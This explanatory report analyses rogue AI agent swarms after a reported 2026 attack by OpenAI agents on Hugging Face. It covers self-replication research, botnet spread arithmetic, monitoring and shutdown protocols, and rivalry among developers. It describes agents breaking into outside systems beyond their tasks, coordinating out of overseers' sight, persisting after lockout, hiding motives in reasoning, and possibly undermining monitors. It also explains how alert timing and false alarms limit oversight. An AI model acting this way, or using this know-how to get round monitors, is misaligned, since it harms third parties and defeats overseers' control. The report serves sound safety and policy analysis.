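A few agents could do enormous damage if every computer they hijacked helped them hijack more. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment", might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He feared that it could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely, usually without their owners noticing.

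Amodei's forecast is only about what a swarm could do. It covers March to September 2027, so nobody can say yet whether he was right.

Security professionals disagreed within days about whether AI agents could hack the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars' worth of damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks even agents would find it nearly impossible to take over the whole internet, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any scenario if they don't have to show how it would happen.

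Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right, because he is talking about damage and she is talking about control. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, although nobody had taken over any computers. A swarm could also do great harm while controlling very little of the internet.

Other critics object to Amodei's starting point. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that OpenAI's sandboxes were extremely lax and that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the attack negligence. But lax security is common outside AI companies too. Ortutay points out that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix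 known weaknesses.

### What a swarm would have to manage

To build a lasting botnet, agents would need a reason to spread. They would also have to get into other people's systems, find enough computing power, keep running, and stay ahead of defenders.

The July agents had no apparent wish to spread. They broke into Hugging Face's servers mostly to learn about their test. But agents can use software that spreads when it helps with a task. In an Anthropic test, three agents rewriting one program used self-replicating malware on one another to win a dispute over the codebase, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. A person could also tell agents to spread. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Ortutay that an AI system might have no clear motive to attack a hospital, but that an extortionist or a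 hostile state would.

Breaking into a network with an AI model can be expensive. Marcus Hutchins, who became known in 2017 for stopping the WannaCry worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help), discusses one test in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. The model took over the whole network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimates that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. But the success rate was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried, and Anthropic has since built stronger models.

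The most common objection in September was about computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked devices do the work, but a swarm also needs somewhere to run its model. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Ortutay that a takeover was "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need huge data centres and few places in the world could host such models. He said he would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

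Black, Stickland and colleagues had already tested five frontier models on four abilities needed for self-replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, getting the copy to run on new computers, and staying there. The models could do many of the tasks involved but posed no credible threat. Palisade Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities, later had agents hack remote computers and copy themselves onto them. According to Live in the Future, the success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Thickstun's point about hardware still applies, though, because each copy needs a machine large enough to run it.

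Anthropic addressed that problem three weeks after Thickstun's comments. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small models could run on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 kinds of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps in replication, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

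That would not necessarily let them spread on the real internet. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). So far, the models good enough to spread are too big for a TV box, and smaller ones make too many errors to do it reliably. Anthropic suggests that a small model might get around this by using the devices it already controls to reach the powerful processors in data centres, but this would mean breaking into much better-protected systems.

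A swarm that spread might be very hard to get rid of because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, it would have no central point to shut off. Ordinary malware already lasts a long time. Hutchins triggered a switch that stopped WannaCry from encrypting files, but the worm never stopped spreading, and he says anyone who puts a new server online will still see it trying to get in.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* argues that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Hutchins replies that this applies mainly to the first break-in. After that, the attacker is on a network the defenders control, and anything it does there can give it away. He also thinks language models are slow, since WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".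 But an agent could be much slower than WannaCry and still outpace many defenders. In 2025, intruders took 29 minutes on average to move from their first foothold to another machine or gain greater privileges, while many organisations need days to respond.

### When one break-in leads to more than one other

A simple model shows why small improvements in these abilities could matter a great deal. Suppose that each compromised system leads, on average, to *R* others. The first system leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*², and so on, so the expected total is:

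1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*), if *R* is below 1

When *R* is 0.9, the total is 10. When *R* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows the expected total after different numbers of rounds of spread. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured *R* for a swarm.

| *R* | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 7 | about 10 | 10 |
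| 1.1 | about 19 | about 1,280 | no limit |
| 1.5 | about 171 | about 1.9 billion | no limit |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight systems, but going from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a small incident into one that keeps growing, even though the agents may be only slightly better at breaking into systems. A developer that tested agents just below the threshold would see outbreaks die out and might reasonably conclude that the danger was small.

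*R* depends on defenders as well as agents. If each hijacked device takes over another every five days and its owner cleans it after four, *R* is 0.8 and the expected total is five devices. If the owner takes six days, *R* is 1.2 and the botnet grows. Faster repairs can therefore stop an outbreak even if devices are no harder to break into.

Real outbreaks eventually stop growing because they run out of targets. Hutchins recalls that in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached almost every system it could infect. Mirai, a botnet of the 2010s, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked above 600,000, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders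 and routers. Those botnets launched hundreds of thousands of attacks but came nowhere near controlling the internet.

An AI worm might have more targets than these did, because it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't. It would probably also spread much more slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, the number would take two months to grow from one to a million, which would give defenders time to respond if they noticed. And since copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, a defence that stopped one copy might well stop most of them.

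A swarm can also do a lot of damage below the threshold if it starts by breaking into many systems. With *R* at 0.9, agents that break into 1,000 systems directly would reach an average of about 10,000 in total. If *R* is zero, they still have the first 1,000, and the harm depends mostly on which systems those are.

### Who can switch the agents off

A company can release a model internally, as a hosted service, or as open weights, and the choice affects who can stop the agents.

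Agents that a company uses internally run on its own machines. This gives them the computing power they need, but it also lets the company stop them all. The difficulty is knowing when to do so, since OpenAI didn't detect the July attack while it was under way.

Internal agents may also work with fewer restrictions than the public version of a model. Like OpenAI, Anthropic turned off the extra safeguards used on its public models when it measured its models' hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The test environments were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, and the models attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise.

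The worst outcome of internal use would be a swarm that the company couldn't find. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes a forecast that within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such a swarm could recruit the company's later, more capable models and weaken the monitoring meant to catch it. It would already be running on some of the best hardware in the world, so it wouldn't have to hijack TV boxes. Like Amodei's forecast, this one is about ability. The July agents were far from achieving such an operation, but they did gain administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

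With a hosted service, far more people can use the model, but the developer can still cut off any of them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, according to AI Productivity's *What Anthropic's Red Team Found Analyzing 832 Malicious AI Accounts*. The share of these accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over the period. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked all the malicious activity it had identified (AP, 2026). It can't block activity it doesn't identify, and Sabin reports that some people stopped by its safeguards switched to open models.

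An agent can also keep running after it loses its account with one provider. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, describes agents that consist of a few small text files and run on whatever model is available, so they can copy themselves just by copying the files. The post compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and doesn't consider it an existential threat. Each copy still needs a model, so hosted providers could cut these agents off if every provider recognised the pattern, but the agents could still use an open model running on someone else's machine.

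Nobody can recall open weights or make the people who download them keep the safeguards. The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* that releasing Mythos Preview openly would pose a credible risk of "civilisational catastrophe", citing the thousands of critical security flaws the model had found. That is good evidence that the model could help attackers, but finding a flaw is only part of a successful attack. In the institute's test, the same model failed to take over an undefended network seven times out of ten.

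A swarm that uses open-weight models still costs money to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that defenders can monitor attackers and cut them off when they use commercial models, while attackers who use open models have to pay for computing. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If Zhou and Freeman are right about small models, attackers could eventually avoid much of that expense by using hijacked devices, and the constraint would disappear for open models first.

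Publishing the weights is therefore the riskiest way to release any given model, because more people can use it and the developer can no longer shut it down. But the most capable model in the world is usually one that only its developer can use, and internal use led to both the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

### The harm so far

No known incident has caused damage close to hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei himself says that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But agents have broken into many other systems, and their developers have sometimes been slow to find out or tell anyone.

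In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

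Outside researchers were the first to uncover some of the activity. They found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left roughly 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI had meant those agents only to read the internet. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that researchers have since identified at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents used in this way. Researchers also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems hadn't confirmed the link when 字母榜 wrote about it in mid-September.

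The total number of incidents is much larger but hard to interpret. By late September, OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'* (Duprey, 2026). An Axios reporter then wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The post, reproduced in *“Swarms of Rogue Agents” Means MALWARE* (Stewartson, 2026), defines an incident as a model taking steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That could be anything from a break-in to a forbidden note on a message board, so the figure is a better guide to how often agents overstep than to how much harm they do. Stewartson, who has run software teams for decades, thinks the companies should stop talking about rogue intelligence and treat their products as malware.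 That label fits the RubyGems packages well enough, but it doesn't help predict which agents will misbehave.

People have also used agents to attack on purpose. An early case was the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes how independent researchers disputed Anthropic's claim that it was an unprecedented automated attack. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos thought the attackers had used existing tools and replaced the usual human operator with an agent. That makes the campaign less novel but no less important, because the number of skilled people often limits how many targets a hacking group can attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) similarly treats new ways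 of breaking in as less of a worry than attackers working faster, against more targets, with fewer resources.

In a case from October 2026, a single Chinese-speaking criminal used agents to attack more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker John Deere (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*). The criminal targeted over 1,200 shopping sites in four countries, and each successful break-in cost about $50 in tokens. At that price, 100 break-ins would cost $5,000, less than Hutchins's lowest estimate for taking over one company network. A shopping site is a far easier target than a whole network, so the gap doesn't show how much cheaper attacks have become. The prices do suggest that criminals can profit from using agents if they pick easy targets.

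The damage seems to have been modest. Deere found no sign that the criminal had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the site involved held none. Another criminal using the same software did steal credit card details.

A rise in attacks using AI agents was already making Hutchins's September assessment out of date. He had written that automated AI attacks were still extremely rare and that most criminals had no interest in them. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*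 (2026).

But the British centre agreed with Hutchins about the remedy. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. In the spread model's terms, these attacks also seem to have had an *R* near zero. As far as the published accounts show, agents attacked each victim from wherever their operator or developer was running them, and no model copied itself from one victim to the next.

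### Whether rogue swarms become more ambitious

A lasting botnet would need agents with a goal of keeping it going. Anderson argues that swarms outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He says this argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how agent swarms could lead to a takeover. He gives three reasons.

An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others into a swarm, because it needs more computing power and help than it can get alone. The July agents partly fit this explanation, since most of them looked for other agents after getting stuck. But they got stuck because some of their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects this to change as models improve, because the agents that still get stuck will be the ones attempting the most ambitious tasks. That seems likely only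 if developers also stop setting impossible tasks, since even very capable agents would get stuck on those.

A swarm's goals could also drift after it forms. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious goals should spread furthest, because they give agents a reason to seek influence over their peers. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the July evidence is mostly against it, since the group stayed interested in its test throughout. In the experiments on self-spreading ideas, the claim that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on some models. But researchers had planted it, so the result doesn't show that agents would come up with such a goal themselves.

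Anderson's remaining reason is that if developers keep shutting swarms down, the survivors will be the ones that hide best and persist longest. OpenAI wiped the first message board, and agents built another within days. But a group of agents could be very good at hiding and come back after every shutdown without ever pursuing more than the answers to a test. Anderson also suggests that accounts of the July attack will end up in training data and could make later models more likely to form swarms, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

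He accepts that what happened in July is mixed evidence for his argument. The group's goal stayed narrow, but its methods did not, and agents trying to pass a test broke into another company. A swarm can therefore be dangerous without having an ambitious goal. But Amodei's forecast requires more than a narrow goal, because a botnet lasts only if something keeps repairing and extending it. When Hugging Face locked out the last of the July agents, several just waited.

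## Whether safeguards can cover large groups of agents

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't use them in the test where the attack began. If these safeguards work as well as OpenAI says, and still work for thousands of agents at a price developers will pay, swarms are a weaker reason to slow AI development.

### The safeguards OpenAI left off

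OpenAI's customers get a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before anything else) and a harness (software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools). The July agents had a simpler, generic prompt. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise computers outside its task. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the harness and prompt that customers get. The company's technical report more cautiously attributes a similar result to "preliminary experiments".

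A hundredfold drop is less reassuring for a swarm than for one agent. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, but suppose one agent in ten would attack outside computers without the production set-up and one in a thousand would with it. Among 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, the chance that at least one would attack would still be 70%, if the agents acted independently. Among 10,000 agents, about ten would attack. One agent can be enough to start an attack, as in July, when one found the Hugging Face logins that the others used. But the same prompt would presumably make the other agents less willing to follow.

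OpenAI also offers customers a feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it. The second model can block the action or ask the user. OpenAI tested auto-review on a set of records from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

OpenAI's other main safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring. Before July, the company monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

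OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own safeguards after the attack. It had also used what it learned from the attack to make its monitor better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The monitor should therefore recognise the July attack, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate with the result, and a monitor that raised alarms constantly would also have raised one in time. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check any of this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

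The claim about monitoring is still believable, because many of the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One called its own attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". Later models may be harder to monitor. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe its motives. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

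OpenAI turned off its hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. It could still have monitored the test without affecting the results, because a system that only reads an agent's records doesn't make the agent any worse at hacking.

### The price of monitoring 10,000 agents

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra, which might have critical hacking abilities, uses tools. IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so these rules would probably have covered the July tests.

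The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring as a whole uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the agents it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks.

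For a run of 10,000 agents, monitoring would therefore use as much computing power as another 2,000 agents. A company with only enough hardware for 10,000 unmonitored agents could run about 8,300 monitored ones. If the work divided evenly among them, an 88-hour job, the length of OpenAI's mathematics project, would take about 106 hours. If the unmonitored job cost $5 million in computing, monitoring would add $1 million.

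An extra 18 hours is very little compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, but his wait would apply once to each much better model, while monitoring uses computing power all the time. If a company monitored everything it ran, monitoring would use a sixth of its computing power, or two months' worth every year. The real share is probably smaller. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said the 20% applied to internal research and that it would not pass the cost on to customers, but didn't say how much of its total computing it monitors.

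Even so, a company that can pay for 10,000 agents can probably afford the 20%. A stronger argument for slowing down than the cost is that monitoring might miss the next attack, or that staff might respond too slowly if it's caught.

### Half an hour to decide

Even if everyone follows OpenAI's new rules, up to an hour could pass between detecting worrying activity and pausing it. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

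The July agents sent an average of about 280 messages and files every half-hour, and more at the peak on 11 July. OpenAI's mathematics agents sent about 15,000 messages in half an hour. No team could read that many in the time, but the rule doesn't require it to. Staff must pause the agents if they are still unsure after half an hour, so a swarm too complicated to understand by then should stop by default.

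If OpenAI had paused the agents an hour after the first leak in July, it would have acted more than ten hours before the most serious part of the attack, but too late to keep login details from spreading. An agent first got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential information at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Login details from Hugging Face's systems were on the message board within 26 minutes, before an alert sent at the 30-minute limit would have arrived. The most serious part, when the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, didn't begin until 16:07. A faster swarm might leave less time to respond.

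An alert also has to lead to the right decision. Staff traced the 27 June alert to the message board but let the test continue. The new rule should make that decision harder, because the alert was clearly not a false alarm. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and this one, for a scan of OpenAI's research network, might not have qualified.

Stopping the agents can then take much longer than deciding to stop them. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down everything running on IM1 and related models, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and stop every agent of a given type or in a given test. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically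 if nobody answers the page, and wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

Larger swarms also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly raises a serious alert about one agent in 10,000 each day. A company with ten agents would get a false alarm about once every three years, while a company with 10,000 would get one a day. If the monitor raised false alarms ten times as often, the larger company would get ten a day, and three teams might spend up to five hours a day clearing them. People who keep getting false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real attacks. The company could also pause only the agent that triggered the alert, which would disrupt less work but leave the rest of the swarm running.

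Staff will need AI to help them sort through alerts, and the outside investigation of the July attack shows how unreliable that help can be. Semafor argued that the investigation tested the idea of using AI to counter rogue AI, and that the idea "came up short". Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript, and still found mistakes in it. But they were trying to reconstruct the motives and teamwork of hundreds of agents. A monitor has the much easier job of recognising that something is badly wrong. The investigation still suggests that staff often won't know what a swarm has been doing by the end of their half-hour, so the requirement to pause when in doubt is very important.

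### Harm that no single record shows

The July attack was in one way an easy case for monitoring, because many individual records contained clear evidence of misconduct. In other cases, every agent's record could look fine.

OpenAI has a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, because actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user has forbidden. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Actions by several agents can add up in the same way, and a monitor that checks each session separately would miss this, however well it checked each one.

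Suppose a company has $100,000 in an account and tells its agents never to let the balance fall below $50,000. Two agents check the balance at the same moment. Each calculates that a $40,000 payment would leave $60,000, and pays. The account now holds $20,000. Both agents followed the rule, and neither agent's record contains anything suspicious, because the mistake lies in the timing of the two payments.

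Agents can also cause harm through sheer numbers. One agent can request a web page ten times without causing trouble, but if 10,000 agents do so in the same minute, the site gets 100,000 requests and may crash. OpenAI's package store went down on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity, although many of those agents were also misusing it individually.

The bank could enforce the $50,000 minimum on the account itself, and the company could limit the total traffic its agents send to any one site. Neither fix requires better monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI is adding detectors for unusual volumes of network traffic, and its planned escalation rules will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. Such measures work well for harms that people have anticipated.

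Looking for unexpected combinations is much harder. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 10,000 form almost 50 million, and some harms involve three or more agents. A monitor could focus on agents that have exchanged messages or used the same system, but it would need a complete record of those contacts, including unplanned ones. OpenAI's 20% figure covers monitoring that examines each agent's sequence of activity. The figure would presumably be higher if the monitoring also compared agents with one another, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate.

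### Permissions, responsibilities and rules

A company can't examine every combination of agents, so it makes sense to limit what the agents can do. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new research tasks the shared login that had let agents leave files for one another in the package store. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits around each sandbox and a separate set around the whole group of computers in case agents break through the first.

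Limits like these scale better than monitoring because they apply to every agent in a growing swarm without extra human attention. They also offer an alternative to Davenport's proposal to ban swarms too large for people to keep track of, a limit he puts at about ten agents. But the July agents got through several of OpenAI's earlier limits by finding flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI therefore advises companies never to rely on a single control, and to keep using their own AI models to look for gaps, since small changes to a system can open new ones.

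People also need clear responsibilities, so that what some staff know, as some knew about the message board, reaches the leaders who have to act on it. OpenAI's revised plan will specify what behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, who can pause or end a run, and who can approve restarting it. Approval for restarts may matter most, because someone responsible for approving the 7 July restart might have asked what the agents had been doing as well as whether the software flaw was fixed. Responsibilities matter among agents too. In the sepsis experiment, naming a safety lead made teams of Claude agents safer.

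The agents need rules of their own, which developers mostly teach through training. OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising when a task is broken and then asking for clarification or stopping. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. The first change could have made a big difference in July, when no OpenAI model had ever solved nearly any of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An agent that could report that its task was impossible would have had little reason to look for other agents.

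### When agents have different owners

Everything OpenAI has changed depends on its owning the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine how the available controls change when it doesn't. They wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department, as a follow-up to their earlier work on groups of agents within one organisation. They distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have:

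| Setting | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | A company's internal system for processing insurance claims | The company, over every agent |
| Several owners with agreed rules | A marketplace where different companies' agents trade | Each company over its own agents, and all of them through the shared rules |
| Open environment | Agents meeting on the open internet | No central authority, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action |

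A single owner can set permissions for every agent, make any of them wait for approval at chosen points, and shut down the whole system. Reid and colleagues advise a company to work out which setting it is in, choose controls to match, and decide whether to deploy the agents. It should keep supervising them after deployment, because one check at the start isn't enough.

When the agents have several owners, no company can do all this alone. Suppose an online shop's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent, and the two talk each other into larger and larger orders. The shop can read its own agent's reasoning but not that of the supplier's agent. The two companies would have to agree beforehand on how much their agents may order, which records to share, and who can halt the trading. The supplier might be slow to halt it, since it profits from large orders until the shop can't pay.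 Reid and colleagues identify such differences in incentives as a source of failures that don't arise when one organisation owns every agent.

The July attack fell into two of these settings. OpenAI owned every agent and could have stopped them all. For Hugging Face, which had agreed no rules with OpenAI about the agents, this was an attack from the open internet, and it could only lock them out. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had no way to insist on it. This is an argument for legal requirements, however fast developers choose to move.

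Reid and colleagues try to identify risks that nobody is currently in a position to control, but they don't recommend particular policies. They warn that some ways of overseeing agents depend on features of today's models that may not last. Their framework helps show who could act, but it doesn't measure how well the controls work.

Testing could provide some of that evidence. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an article on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, proposes that AI companies test how their different models interact and publish the results. This would be a group version of the "model card" that developers already publish for each new model. Companies may not want to share data with competitors, so the article suggests that governments could encourage or require the tests. It also suggests a universal identification system for agents,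 similar to the internet addresses that computers use, which would make it easier to hold someone accountable.

The article illustrates the danger with an invented disaster in 2028. A minor bug takes down a large internet provider, and companies' agents rent servers from its competitors. The competitors' agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Other companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities start rolling blackouts. Every agent does what its owner intended, so no company would have seen anything wrong by monitoring its own agents. Slower development of new models wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since none of these agents needs to be especially capable.

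Testing models together is feasible on a small scale. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a sixteenth would add only 15 more. Such tests could reveal that two companies' models tend to fix prices or fight, as copies of one model have done in Anthropic's experiments. They would be less likely to reveal the cascade in the article, which depends mainly on the agents' jobs and which systems they control. To find that kind of failure, cloud providers and power companies would have to test their agents together too, ideally on simulated networks.

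## Whether developers can slow down while their rivals do not

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 for several weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns. The company then set the launch for Thursday 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The agents' largest message board had appeared inside OpenAI the night before that date, and the attack on Hugging Face began the day after it. A few of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on IM1, which OpenAI never meant to launch.

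To prevent the attack, a pause therefore had to cover OpenAI's internal work. A longer delay to the public launch would have made no difference. If OpenAI had paused training before 11 June, when IM1's training seems to have begun, the model wouldn't have existed. A later pause could still have worked if it had stopped tests in which agents used tools.

After OpenAI discovered the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. If it had done the same on 5 July, when it took its package store offline, it would have delayed the tests that restarted two days later. OpenAI's policy team says the company now applies its safeguards earlier in training and to more of its internal testing, as well as before public release.

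But internal work is also how a company gets ahead of its rivals, and they can't easily see whether it has slowed down.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, decide each month whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one month, with A's first. A higher number is better for that developer.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
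| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in the AI industry.

The companies can escape this dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. Each could promise to slow down until it catches the other racing, and to race from then on. A company that cheats for a month then gains *g*, which is 4 − 3 = 1 in the table. If the other company notices, the cheat loses the benefit of cooperation, *l*, which is 3 − 1 = 2, in every month that follows.

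Let *d* be the probability that the other company notices, and δ the probability that the race continues for another month. If it does continue, it lasts another 1/(1 − δ) months on average. Keeping the promise is worthwhile when the gain from cheating is no larger than the expected loss:

*g* ≤ δ*dl* / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 18*d*, so a 6% chance of being noticed is enough to deter cheating. If a month of secret work is worth 9 instead of 1, the chance has to be at least 50%. If it is worth more than 18, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheater gains more in a month than it expects to lose afterwards.

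A shorter race also makes the promise harder to keep. If there is an even chance each month that the race will end, the companies need a 50% chance of noticing a breach even when the gain is only 1. Recursive self-improvement could both increase the gain from a breach and shorten the race. A month of secret research by AI agents might give one company a large advantage, and that company might win before anyone could respond.

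Amodei's embedded evaluators would raise *d* because they could see internal training and testing. A rival can see a public release for itself, but it could hardly have known about IM1. Companies that monitored an agreement only by watching for new products would miss most of the breaches that matter.

The table may also be wrong about what companies want. A developer that seriously feared its own next model might value racing ahead of a slower rival at 2 instead of 4. If both developers had this fear, neither would want to race while the other slowed down, so an agreement would hold without punishment. They could still both race if each expected the other to, but a credible assurance would be enough to prevent this. How much enforcement an agreement needs therefore depends partly on how dangerous companies think their own models are, and they have commercial reasons to think the danger is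 small.

### How far a lead would stretch

A company that is ahead can slow down alone for a while without falling behind. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the American frontier by some months, though the gap varies by task. In August, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models behind the July attack.

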